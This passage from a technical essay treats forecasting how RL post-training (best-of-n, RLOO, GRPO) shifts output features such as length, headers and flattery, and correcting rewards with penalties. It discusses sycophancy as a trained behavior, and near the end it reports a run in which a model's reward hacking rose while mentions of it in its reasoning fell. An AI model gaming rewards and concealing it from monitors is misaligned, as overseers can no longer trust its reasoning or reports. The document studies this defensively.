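The pool is a poor substitute for a test run of reinforcement learning, because best-of-n can't move the policy very far. Hilton and Gao write that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to get that far. Shapira and colleagues do use best-of-n in roughly this way, as a source of optimization pressure in their sycophancy experiment.

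Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning differ even at the same KL divergence from the base model. According to Hilton and Gao, best-of-n uses KL more efficiently than reinforcement learning when the KL is small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) that the gold reward follows a different functional form under each method as optimization against the proxy proceeds.

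Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested whether a benchmark for reward models predicts results under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, and the benchmark's scores correlated at 0.87 with the average results. They then trained the same starting model with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Here low scores identified poor reward models, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. When the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, PPO often brought no improvement, even with reward models near the top of the benchmark.

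So a reward model that works well for best-of-16 can still be a bad choice for PPO. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) provides somewhat more encouraging evidence, though it is also indirect. It compares the rankings of reward models on three benchmarks with their rankings under best-of-n and PPO. For its own benchmark, the Spearman rank correlation is 0.26 with best-of-n and 0.37 with PPO, and another measure of ranking agreement gives 0.918 and 0.927. The other two benchmarks also score almost the same under both methods. We would expect these results if best-of-n and PPO ranked the reward models similarly. However, both papers measure the quality of the results. A team could misjudge which reward model gives the best answers and still forecast correctly that answers will get longer.

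How often the base model produces the behavior seems to matter more. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a version trained by reinforcement learning to draw what the prompt asks for. On the four-fifths of prompts that didn't specify a position, best-of-16 from the base model was about as good as one image from the trained model. On prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person found a correct image among eight base images for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. Part of the difference may come from how images were picked, because Bhatnagar's main method used a different model from the training reward. But this can't explain the 52%, since a person picked those images.

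The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the base model had missed in 128 tries. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved half of them. On such prompts, a pool of 16 would usually contain no successes. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which models write code that draws pictures. Fitted lines suggest that an early checkpoint would need between a million and 100 million samples to match later ones. The fits extrapolate a long way, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the number needed is far larger than any practical pool.

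Best-of-n is a more direct guide to training that imitates its outputs. Beirami and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2 fine-tuned the model on best-of-n outputs. For a single round of such training, the pool estimate at the chosen n describes the responses the model learns to copy.

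## Computing the shift under reinforcement learning

In best-of-n, n determines how far each feature moves, but a training run has no such setting. Developers may stop a run well short of the tilted policy, and some leave out the KL penalty, so we need to forecast the shift after a given number of steps. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), for example, reports experiments without the penalty (β = 0), where 1/β is infinite and the formula for the optimum gives no usable forecast. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors, with capabilities improving and no sign of a plateau.

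### One training step

Training algorithms work with the advantage of a response, which is its reward minus a baseline for the same prompt. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the method behind most of Wang and colleagues' runs, the baseline is the average reward of the other responses sampled for that prompt. Suppose that one step multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η × advantage) and then rescales:

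π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η A(y)).

Here A(y) is the advantage and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. This is an idealization, because a real step changes weights that all responses share.

The idealized step is an exponential tilt of the current policy with strength η. The derivation for the tilted policy therefore carries over:

change in mean f in one step ≈ η × Cov_t(f, r),

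where the subscript means that the covariance is under the policy at step t. The baseline drops out because it is the same for every response to a prompt.

Without a KL penalty, t steps multiply each base probability by exp(ηt × reward) and rescale the results to sum to 1. The run therefore passes through the same tilted policies as before, reaching θ = ηt after t steps, and κ is the learning rate times the number of steps. In the Great Wall example with η = 0.01, 100 steps add 84 words to the average response, whereas the linear formula gives 100.

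A penalty has little effect at first because it pulls the policy back in proportion to how far the policy has moved, which is zero at the start. The early κ therefore doesn't depend on β.

### Selection among responses

In Price's terms, the fitness of a response is w = π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y), and the change in the mean of f is exactly Cov_t(w, f). For a small step, w is about 1 + ηA, which gives the one-step law. Price's full equation has a second term for traits that change between parent and offspring. It is zero for features of the text, but it can matter for measurements inside the model, such as the activity of a group of neurons.

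Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tested the exact version. They first trained a toy policy with one adjustable number for each of 16 responses to 512 prompts. The reward depended on a hidden quality, and a yes-or-no trait was correlated with that quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when negative, and the summed covariances reproduced how its frequency changed during training.

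Soubki and colleagues measured w for real language models by scoring the same responses with the model before and after each update. In a 20-step run on math problems, the covariances had a correlation of 0.98 with the changes in 15 internal features. We should expect close agreement because the equation is an identity, so the experiment mostly shows that the sampling error was small. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism and write that a forecast needs further assumptions. Replacing the measured w with 1 + ηA is one such assumption.

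One part of the experiment is closer to a forecast, because the researchers had chosen the features by their correlation with the reward before training. Positively correlated features generally rose and negatively correlated ones generally fell, but both leveled off after three to five steps while accuracy kept improving.

If the steps are very small, we can treat training as continuous and measure time as η times the number of steps. The update then becomes

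rate of change of π(y) = π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing types in a population. Responses with above-average rewards become more probable, and the average reward rises as they do. The mean of f changes at the rate Cov_t(f, r), as in the earlier slope rule for θ.

If f is the reward itself, its mean rises at a rate equal to its variance. This is a form of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) points out that the theorem holds for the instantaneous change in the logarithm of fitness but not for offspring counted once per generation. The reward corresponds to the logarithm of fitness here, because the update exponentiates it.

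The connection with machine learning is fairly old. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) cites 2003 work by Tuyls and colleagues. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar selection rule for GRPO, a more recent training method.

### How the shift levels off

With a KL penalty, each step also subtracts ηβ log(π_t/π₀) from the log probability of a response. Suppose two runs start from the same model with the same settings, one with the old reward model and one with the new. D_t(y) is the logarithm of the second run's probability for response y divided by the first run's. At each step the difference in reward, Δr, adds to D_t and the penalty removes a fixed fraction of it:

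D_{t+1} = D_t + η(Δr − βD_t),

apart from a constant that the rescaling removes. Since D starts at zero, the solution is Δr × (1 − (1 − ηβ)^t)/β, and for small ηβ the power is close to exp(−ηβt). The second policy is thus the first one tilted by Δr, and to first order the two runs' means of f differ by

Δs(t) = (1 − exp(−ηβt))/β × Cov(f, Δr).

Wang and colleagues obtain this curve for a reward change along a single feature. Strictly, the covariance should be computed under the first run's policy at step t, so using samples from the start of training assumes that the covariance hasn't changed much since then.

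The curve starts with a slope of η × Cov(f, Δr) and levels off at Cov(f, Δr)/β. Its time constant, the number of steps it takes to cover 63% of the distance, is 1/(ηβ). Halving β therefore doubles the plateau and the time constant but leaves the initial slope alone. For a covariance of 5 words and η = 0.1:

| β | Initial slope (words per step) | Time constant (steps) | Plateau (words) | Shift at step 10 | Shift at step 200 |
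|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 4.9 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 4.8 | 43 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 4.5 | 25 |

These values of β are easy to distinguish in a long run but not in a short one. If all three signatures hold in a real run, the policy is approaching the tilted optimum, and κ tends to 1/β. If only the initial slope matches, κ is just an effective learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the plateau and time constant depended on β, but more weakly than the formula implies. They conjecture that training contains an extra pull toward the starting policy, perhaps from finite step sizes or from limits on each update. An extra pull of strength β₀ would replace β with β + β₀ everywhere in the curve. If β₀ were equal to the original β, halving β would raise the plateau by only a third.

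Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, derive a similar exponential approach for the mean reward, with a restoring force proportional to β. In practice, momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, slows the start, so the first few steps move the policy less than ηt suggests. Training on responses from an older version of the model weakens the damping, and with enough delay the reward can oscillate or become unstable. Their curves fit the training rewards of three language models with an R² of at least 0.91. This is encouraging about the shape, but it is weak evidence that β determines the rate, because many curves that rise and flatten would fit about as well.

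### Dividing rewards by their spread

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward, and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, s. The subtraction is almost the same as in RLOO. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that it gives the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for that. The division matters more. The one-step law becomes

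change in mean f ≈ η × average over prompts of Cov(f, r/s).

On each prompt, Cov(f, r/s) is the feature's correlation with the reward times the feature's standard deviation, so a prompt with widely spread rewards no longer counts for more than the others.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation on each prompt, while RLOO does not, and this can change the sign of a forecast. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 on each of two prompts. On the first prompt, rewards have a standard deviation of 4 and a correlation of −0.5 with the feature. On the second, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8. The feature's covariances with the raw reward are −2 and 0.4, so its average falls under RLOO. Its covariances with the normalized reward are −0.5 and 0.8, so its average rises under GRPO.

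*SocialRL* (2026) notes that a change in the learning rate can absorb the division by s. This works for one prompt, but a run uses the same learning rate for all its prompts, and their spreads differ.

GRPO divides the advantage by s, the standard deviation of the rewards on a prompt, so the mean reward on that prompt rises at a rate proportional to Cov(r, r/s) = s, instead of s² as under RLOO. For a pass/fail reward with success rate p, s is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and 0.22 for one that it solves 5% of the time. The first prompt's reward rises 5.3 times as fast as the second's under RLOO but only 2.3 times as fast under GRPO. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on a dataset of 215,608 math problems, dividing by s raises the share of the total update that goes to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

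Groups used in training are small, which reduces the effect. If all eight responses to a prompt fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. At a success rate of 5%, this happens for about two groups in three. Bay and Yearick find that on such a prompt, groups of eight produce on average 54% of the large-group update, compared with 93% at a success rate of one half. A forecaster who computes s from a large pool of pass/fail rewards will give too much weight to the hardest prompts. Splitting the pool into groups of the size used in training avoids this.

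For a change of reward model, the forecaster divides each model's scores by that model's own spread before taking the difference:

Cov(f, r_new/s_new) − Cov(f, r_old/s_old).

If the new model's scores are double the old ones, this is zero. Under RLOO, the same change would have the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

### What shared weights change

So far we have assumed that training can change each response's probability independently. A language model instead uses one set of weights for all responses to all prompts. Even with a separate adjustable number (a logit) for each response, the usual training rule, plain gradient ascent, doesn't quite follow the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that the natural gradient, which measures a step's size by how much it changes the probabilities, follows the equation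 exactly. Plain gradient ascent follows a "warped" version, in which each response's advantage is multiplied by its current probability.

Suppose a model gives a stock answer 50% of the time, and this answer contains a joke and earns a reward of 0. It gives each of 25 other answers with jokes 1% of the time, and each of these earns 3. The remaining 25% of the time, it gives an answer without a joke, which earns 0.6. Answers with jokes earn 1 on average, so the covariance between jokes and reward is positive, and the replicator equation makes jokes more common. Plain gradient ascent initially makes them rarer, because it moves the stock answer down much faster than it moves each rare answer up.

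With shared weights, a step also changes responses that nobody sampled. The policy gradient adds up, over the sampled responses, the advantage times the gradient of the response's log probability, meaning the direction in which the weights would have to move to make it more likely. To first order, the effect on any response y is

change in log π(y) ≈ η × average over samples y′ of K(y, y′) A(y′).

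The kernel K is the dot product of the gradients of two responses, y and y′, which may answer different prompts. K is large when the weight changes that make y′ more likely also make y more likely. The covariance law is the special case in which training on a response changes only that response's probability, and all responses' probabilities are equally easy to change in relative terms.

Real kernels are far from this. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits the kernel into two parts, one of which depends on how similar the model's internal representations are. The average cosine similarity between representations from different samples was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means they point in the same direction. An update on one response therefore affects many others.

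*Steepest Paths First* (2026) shows when the covariance still predicts the shift. The variation among responses can be split into independent patterns, or modes, and changing the weights moves some modes more easily than others. A feature's covariance with the reward is the sum of the modes' contributions. Under a plain gradient step, the feature shifts in proportion to a weighted sum, with each contribution multiplied by its mode's ease (an eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix). If two modes contribute 3 and −1, the covariance is 2. But if the second mode is five times as easy to move as the first, the feature shifts in proportion to 3 − 5 = −2.

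If all the contributions have the same sign, the covariance gives the correct direction of the shift, and the average ease becomes part of κ. That average differs between features, which is a good reason to fit a separate κ for each.

For training on reasoning problems, *Steepest Paths First* compares the ordinary gradient with one that damps the easiest modes, at the same KL divergence. Damping removes 85% to 87% of the predicted growth in log length but keeps 87% to 96% of the predicted gain in accuracy. These figures are predictions from the first step, not results of full runs. Both cases use the same samples and rewards, so a forecast from the covariance alone would not distinguish them.

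Even the natural gradient doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) studies a rule that weights responses by length. The natural direction never lowers the average reward to first order if every response's probability can change freely, but the exact natural update can lower it in a family of policies with only one adjustable parameter.

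*MMR1* (2025) proves that the gain in reward from one step is at least proportional to the reward variance, but the proof assumes that the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of that variance. With shared weights, whether this assumption holds depends on the model as well as the rewards. Low variance predicts slow improvement more reliably than high variance predicts fast improvement. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that when the reward model gives the initial policy's responses similar scores, both the proxy and the gold reward rise slowly.

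Another experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows the effect of sharing across prompts. They trained a small model on four-option arithmetic questions with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. For a model that guesses at random, the covariance between following the hint and being correct is 3/16 when the hint is right and −1/16 when it is wrong. If a fraction a of the hints are right, the average covariance is (4a − 1)/16, which is positive when a is above 25%.

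On test questions with wrong hints, following the hint never earns a reward, so the covariance law applied to those questions alone forecasts that the model will follow hints less often. But by the end of training, one of three runs with 50% accurate hints followed almost every wrong hint, as did two of three runs at 75% and two of three at 90%. At 10% and 25%, the hints had almost no effect by the end. The covariance averaged over the training prompts therefore predicts the direction of the shift better than the covariance on the test questions, presumably because a model that can't yet do the arithmetic can't tell good hints from bad ones. This average still can't predict which runs will learn the shortcut, since all of them started from the same model.

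A forecaster with access to the weights can measure the kernel. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compares copies of a model whose earlier rewards had depended on their own answers with copies whose rewards had not. On two of four new tasks, the first group started behind but learned faster. A linear model built from each copy's starting answers and its response to a training step predicted this before training began. Over the first eight updates, its average error was 0.51 points of reward, while the groups differed by 3.3 to 5.4 points. When the researchers swapped these two inputs between copies, the advantage followed the response to a training step and not the starting answers, so a forecast from samples alone would have missed it.

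### Fitting κ on a past run

Most teams will find it easier to estimate κ from a run they have already done. They can't use the configured learning rate instead, because it scales changes in the weights, while η scales changes in log probabilities. Wang and colleagues configured a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which comes to 0.0004 when multiplied by 200 steps. The coefficients they fitted were more than 100,000 times larger than that, though still well below 1/β.

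To fit κ, a team samples the model from the start of the past run and computes the covariance of the feature with the change in reward. It then measures the shift that the run produced relative to a control run with the old reward, and divides that shift by the covariance. If the covariance was 2 words and answers became 80 words longer than in the control run, κ is 40. A new reward model with a covariance of 1.5 words should then add about 60 words. With several past edits, the least-squares estimate of κ is the sum of covariance times shift, divided by the sum of squared covariances. A past edit whose covariance was close to zero is useless on its own, because noise dominates the ratio of shift to covariance.

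*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) provides some independent evidence that past runs are informative. It studies which problems a model will get better at. In one set of runs, a checkpoint from a different run predicted the gains better than any signal from the base model. In another set, the score for predicting a held-out run rose from 0.54 with one other run to 0.66 with four, and only to 0.67 with seven. These results concern accuracy on individual problems, not features such as length, but they suggest that a few past runs are enough.

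The fitted κ applies only to one training setup and one number of steps. If the time constant is 100 steps, the curve is 86% of the way to its plateau at step 200 and 39% at step 50. To use a κ from step 200 at step 50, the team would multiply it by 0.46, rather than the 0.25 that scaling by the number of steps would give. A different β changes both the plateau and the time constant, so it requires a new estimate, or at least two past runs from which to estimate any extra pull.

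The reward scale has to match too. Wang and colleagues standardized their rewards by dividing by 2.161, so applying their κ to covariances computed from the raw scores would forecast shifts 2.16 times too large. Under RLOO, a new reward model with more widely spread scores also moves the policy further in the same number of steps. The covariance accounts for this to first order, but the policy sooner leaves the region where the first-order forecast is accurate.

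Doubling the learning rate doubles the early κ only if nothing else limits the updates. Many algorithms clip them, so a response gets no further push once its probability has moved a set distance from its value at sampling. Clipping does nothing on the first update after sampling, but larger steps trigger it more often, and it affects the responses with the strongest push first. κ then grows more slowly than the learning rate, and by different amounts for different features.

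Changing the prompts can also make the estimate out of date. Reflection changed the mixture of tasks five times during its run, and the larger shifts in response length coincided with changes toward longer tasks. In a run like that, each phase has its own covariances and probably its own κ.

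## Measuring the covariance and correcting the reward

A forecast takes a few thousand scored responses and some arithmetic. Wang and colleagues give a recipe for comparing an old and a new reward model. With the arithmetic and the error estimate written out, it goes as follows:

1. Choose a few hundred prompts of the kind that training will use.
2. Draw about 16 responses to each prompt from the current model, with the decoding settings of the planned run.
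3. Score every response with both reward models, on the scale that training will use, and take the new score minus the old one.
4. Measure every feature of interest on every response.
5. Within each prompt, subtract the prompt's mean from the feature and from the score difference. Multiply the two centered values for each response, add up the products, and divide by the number of responses minus one.
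6. Average the results over prompts. The sign of the average is the forecast direction.
7. Estimate the sampling error by resampling prompts, and disregard signs that could be noise.
8. Multiply by a κ fitted on a past run to forecast the size.

A team with only one reward model uses that model's score in place of the difference. To compare features measured in different units, such as words and headers, the team divides each covariance by the feature's within-prompt standard deviation.

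### Headers under a new reward model

Here is the arithmetic for two prompts with three responses each.

| Prompt | Headers | Old score | New score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study plan | 4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Study plan | 6 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Study plan | 8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Quick question | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Quick question | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Quick question | 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

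The study plans have an average of 6 headers and an average difference of 0.8. The products of the centered values are −0.8, 0 and −0.8, which gives a covariance of −0.8. The covariance for the quick question is −0.1, so the average of the two covariances is −0.45. With a κ of 2, the forecast is 0.9 fewer headers per response than a run with the old reward model would produce.

If the team pools all six responses without centering, the covariance is +1.14 and the forecast is 2.3 more headers. The sign reverses because the new model scores every study plan higher than the old model did, and study plans have many headers. Training can't act on that difference between prompts.

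Headers should become more common than they are today under either reward model, but less so under the new one, because the new scores still have a slightly positive within-prompt covariance with headers (0.1, against 0.55 for the old scores).

### Prompts, decoding and reward scales

The prompts should come from the same source as the training prompts, because the first-order shift is an average over the prompts the model trains on. But a random sample may contain very few prompts where the behavior can occur. If 2% of training prompts state a false belief, a sample of 200 has about four, which is too few to measure flattery. The team can oversample such prompts and report their results separately, or write new ones. Shapira and colleagues, for example, take factual questions and add a sentence such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X is wrong.

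Even then, a model may give the user's wrong answer because it makes the same mistake on its own. To account for this, Soubki and colleagues asked each arithmetic question twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They counted how much more often the model chose a given wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested another one.

Decoding settings include the temperature, the length limit and the chat template, meaning the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. Wang and colleagues at first left out the template. Their estimates of how much deleting a feature from a response lowers the score came out 2.6 to 3.8 times too high, and they discarded the samples. The length limit cuts off the ends of long answers, including any closing summary. At 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), it cut off about 3% of their responses, which is probably harmless.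 If it had cut off 30%, the length covariance would mostly describe the shorter answers.

Both reward models should score the same responses, because separate samples for each would add noise unrelated to the change of model.

The forecast should standardize scores with the same constants as the run, but standardizing over a mixed set of prompts doesn't equalize the spread within prompts. If a reward model mainly distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones, its standardized scores will vary little among answers to the same prompt, so it will change the policy only weakly. Among the six edited reward models in Wang and colleagues' main analysis, which all used the same constants, the within-prompt spread ranged from 0.97 to 1.56 times that of the control. Under RLOO this spread acts like a learning rate, so a team should record it for both reward models before comparing anything else.

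### Detecting the feature

Rules are the simplest detectors. Wang and colleagues count markdown headers, bold spans, and bullets or numbers at the start of a line, and they call a final paragraph a summary if it opens with a summary phrase. Rules take little compute and give the same result every time. They also let researchers delete a feature cleanly and see how the score changes, which is the basis of a rival predictor. But they only work for features that follow a regular pattern in the text, which flattery usually doesn't.

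Shapira and colleagues list three kinds of flattery detector: a language model used as a judge, a small model trained to detect flattery, and a linear probe, which detects it from the model's internal activity. All of them make mistakes. Suppose a judge flags 80% of flattering responses and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If its mistakes are unrelated to the reward, the measured covariance is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 times the true one. The forecast then has the right sign but is too small, though a κ fitted with the same judge still gives correct forecasts of that judge's readings.

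Judge errors that are correlated with the reward are a more serious problem. If the judge tends to call long answers flattering and the reward model gives long answers higher rewards, the measured covariance can be positive even if flattery has no effect on the reward. One check is to have people label about a hundred high-reward responses and as many low-reward ones, then compare the judge's error rates in the two groups.

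With learned internal features, nobody has to think of the behavior in advance. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 32,768 features, and they scored each response on each feature by the feature's highest activation in the response. Many such features have no obvious meaning, so a person may still need to read the responses where a feature is active to understand a forecast that it will rise.

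The meaning of an internal feature may also change during training, because the direction that represents a concept can rotate. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by training only the layers after the one they measured, which they concede may be impractical in real training. For a feature of the text, it is simpler to measure it by running a frozen copy of the starting model on the trained model's responses. The feature is then a fixed function of the response, as the covariance formula requires.

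### How precise the estimate is

Centering removes one degree of freedom per prompt, so 200 prompts with 16 responses each leave 200 × 15 = 3,000. If the feature and the reward are related in the same way on every prompt, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 1/√3,000, or 0.018. A measured correlation of 0.05 would be almost three standard errors from zero.

Prompts are usually less alike than that. A reward model might favor headers in tutorials and mark them down in condolence letters. If the true correlation varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error becomes

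√((0.3² + 1/15) / 200) ≈ 0.028.

In practice the forecaster doesn't know how much the correlation varies, but can compute an interval without knowing this by bootstrapping over prompts. The forecaster draws 200 prompts from the pool with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and keeps all 16 responses to each. The forecaster then recomputes the average covariance, repeats the draw and the calculation at least a thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling single responses instead would treat all 3,200 as independent evidence and usually make the interval too narrow.

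Wang and colleagues counted a forecast sign for their quality measures only if this interval excluded zero. For headers, lists and similar features, they instead required the sign to be the same at all six checkpoints from which they started training. This guards against quirks of a single checkpoint, which resampling from that checkpoint cannot reveal.

By the error formula, adding prompts reduces the standard error more than adding responses per prompt. In the example above, doubling the responses per prompt to 32 lowers the standard error from 0.028 to 0.025, while doubling the number of prompts lowers it to 0.020. Even with the total fixed at 3,200 responses, 800 prompts with four responses each would give 0.023. I would still lean toward 16 responses per prompt if the same pool is also needed for best-of-n estimates or for GRPO, where the forecaster needs the spread of rewards on each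 prompt. For RLOO alone, more prompts with fewer responses each are probably better.

### Screening many features

A team that checks 20 named behaviors at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the reward change affects none of them. With 32,768 internal features, it should expect about 1,600. Dividing the 5% by the number of features (the Bonferroni correction) reduces the expected number of false alarms to 0.05, but a feature must then be about 4.8 standard errors from zero. At a standard error of 0.018, that is a correlation of 0.09, so the test will miss many real but weaker effects.

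The highest-ranked features also tend to look stronger than they are, because they rank high partly by chance. Soubki and colleagues ranked features by their correlation with reward on one set of samples and confirmed them on another. The estimate from the second set doesn't have this bias, so it is the one to multiply by κ.

They also kept only features that were active in at least 10% of samples. This makes sense for an experiment that has to measure changes accurately, but a team looking for unpleasant surprises might not want such a filter, because it could easily have excluded OpenAI's goblins.

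A feature that never appears in the pool gets a forecast of zero and a bootstrap interval of zero to zero. The interval looks precise but carries almost no information. Even if all 3,200 responses were independent, finding none with the feature would only show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below about 0.1%. Soubki and colleagues note that a trait can't rise or fall if no response to any prompt has it, but this applies to every response the model could write, not just the ones sampled. The entry for an absent feature should be "unknown", and forecasting it takes methods made for rare events.

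### Choosing a penalty

If the forecast is unwelcome, the team can change the reward before training. Reflection used forecasts from its starting checkpoint to design filters and reward changes meant to suppress answers with heavy templates and unnecessary markdown.

It helps to first find which part of the reward causes the problem. Many rewards are weighted sums of components, and a feature's covariance with the total is the same weighted sum of its covariances with the components. Suppose the length covariance is 6 words, of which a helpfulness score contributes 1 and a completeness checklist contributes 5. Halving the checklist's weight then reduces the covariance to 3.5 words. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that serves a similar purpose by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

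If no component is clearly at fault, the team can subtract a penalty for the feature itself. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting λ times the trait's score without saying how large λ should be. The covariance gives a value. With a penalty of c per unit of the feature f, the new covariance is

Cov(f, r − cf) = Cov(f, r) − c Var(f),

which is zero when

c = Cov(f, r) / Var(f).

This coefficient is the slope of a within-prompt regression of reward on the feature. With many prompts, the covariance and variance are each averaged over prompts. For a new reward model, the difference between the new and old models' scores replaces r, and the penalty keeps the feature at the level the old reward model would have produced.

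In the Great Wall example, length has a covariance of 100 with the reward and a variance of 12,500, so c is 0.008 points per word. At a large tilt of θ = 1, the mean length would rise from 250 words to 334 without the penalty, but fall to 248 with it.

This value of c is right for RLOO and for weak exponential tilts. Under GRPO, the spread of the corrected rewards also depends on c, so the team has to try several values and recompute the normalized covariance for each. Best-of-n also needs a search, in which the team subtracts the penalty, reranks the pool, and adjusts c until the estimated shift is zero. Both searches use scores the team already has.

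### What a penalty does to other features

A penalty on length also affects everything that varies with length. For a second feature g, the covariance with the corrected reward is

Cov(g, r) − c Cov(g, f).

In the Great Wall example, flattery has a covariance of −0.25 with the reward, so without a length penalty it should fall. Its covariance with length is −50, so the penalty changes its covariance with the reward to −0.25 + 0.008 × 50 = +0.15, and flattery should rise. The exact figures at θ = 1 confirm both forecasts. Flattery falls from 50% to 27% without the penalty and rises to 65% with it.

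This happens because the reward in this example equals exactly 0.02 points per word, plus 3 points for flattery, minus 5. If two answers have the same length, the flattering one scores higher. The original reward discouraged flattery only because the flattering answers happened to be short, and the length penalty removed that effect.

A team could hold both features fixed by regressing the reward on both at once. Here the penalties would be 0.02 per word and 3 for flattery, and all four responses would score −5. No feature would shift, because the reward would no longer distinguish between the responses. Real rewards depend on many more than two features, but holding each one fixed still removes some of the signal. With the length penalty alone, the first-order gain in the original reward falls to 1 − 0.8² = 36% of what it was, because length and reward have a correlation of 0.8.

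That loss matters if the lost reward reflected real quality. To check, the team can use a stronger judge's scores as g in the formula above. If their covariance with the corrected reward is still clearly positive, the penalty is probably acceptable. Since the pool is already scored, the team can also run every other feature through the same formula before choosing c.

### The exact penalty for a yes-or-no feature

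The regression slope cancels only the first-order shift. For a yes-or-no feature at the tilted optimum, Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty that prevents any increase, whatever the strength of the tilt. Let m₁ be the mean of exp(θr) among base responses with the feature and m₀ the mean among those without it. The penalty for a prompt is

λ = (1/θ) log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative.

Before rescaling, the tilt multiplies the total probability of responses with the feature by m₁ and of those without it by m₀. A penalty of λ on the feature multiplies m₁ by exp(−θλ). The feature's share stays the same when m₁ exp(−θλ) = m₀, which gives λ = ln(m₁/m₀)/θ. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, the tilt already reduces the feature's share, and no penalty is needed.

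For small θ, the formula reduces to the difference in mean reward between responses with the feature and responses without it. The regression slope for a yes-or-no feature is the same difference, so the two penalties agree when the tilt is weak. They differ when the rewards in one group are more spread out. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt flatter the user and score either 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the other half correct the user and always score 2. The means are equal, so the regression slope is zero and gives no penalty. But at θ = 0.5, flattery would rise from 50% to 61%, because the answers that score 4 would become much more common. The exact penalty is 0.87 points.

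Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the uncorrected optimum, among all policies that don't make flattery more common than in the base model. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of compute, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so they derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. It keeps the average rate of flattery from rising, though the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

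Their correction is a theorem, and they haven't tested it in training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. It isn't known whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. The formula also needs θ, and a run that stops short of the optimum has no exact θ. A team that has fitted κ on past runs could try using κ in place of θ. For a short run, the regression slope is easier to estimate and should do about as well.

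### A penalty acts on the detector

So far we have treated the detector's labels as if they were the behavior itself. Suppose 30% of responses are flattering, and the judge again flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. If a team computes c from the judge's labels and subtracts it from the reward whenever the judge flags a response, the share of flagged responses will not change to first order. But the penalty cancels only about 48% of the shift in flattery, because it misses some flattering responses and falls on some that aren't flattering. This happens even when the judge's errors are random and the model has not learned anything about the judge.

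Training then increases the share of agreeing responses that the judge fails to detect, because they earn the reward for agreeing without the penalty and so score higher than those it detects. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector of agreement is noisy, and that optimizing against it risks exploiting its systematic errors.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect, and Cheng (2026) quotes its main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analyzed an existing training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, terms related to reward hacking (getting a high grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

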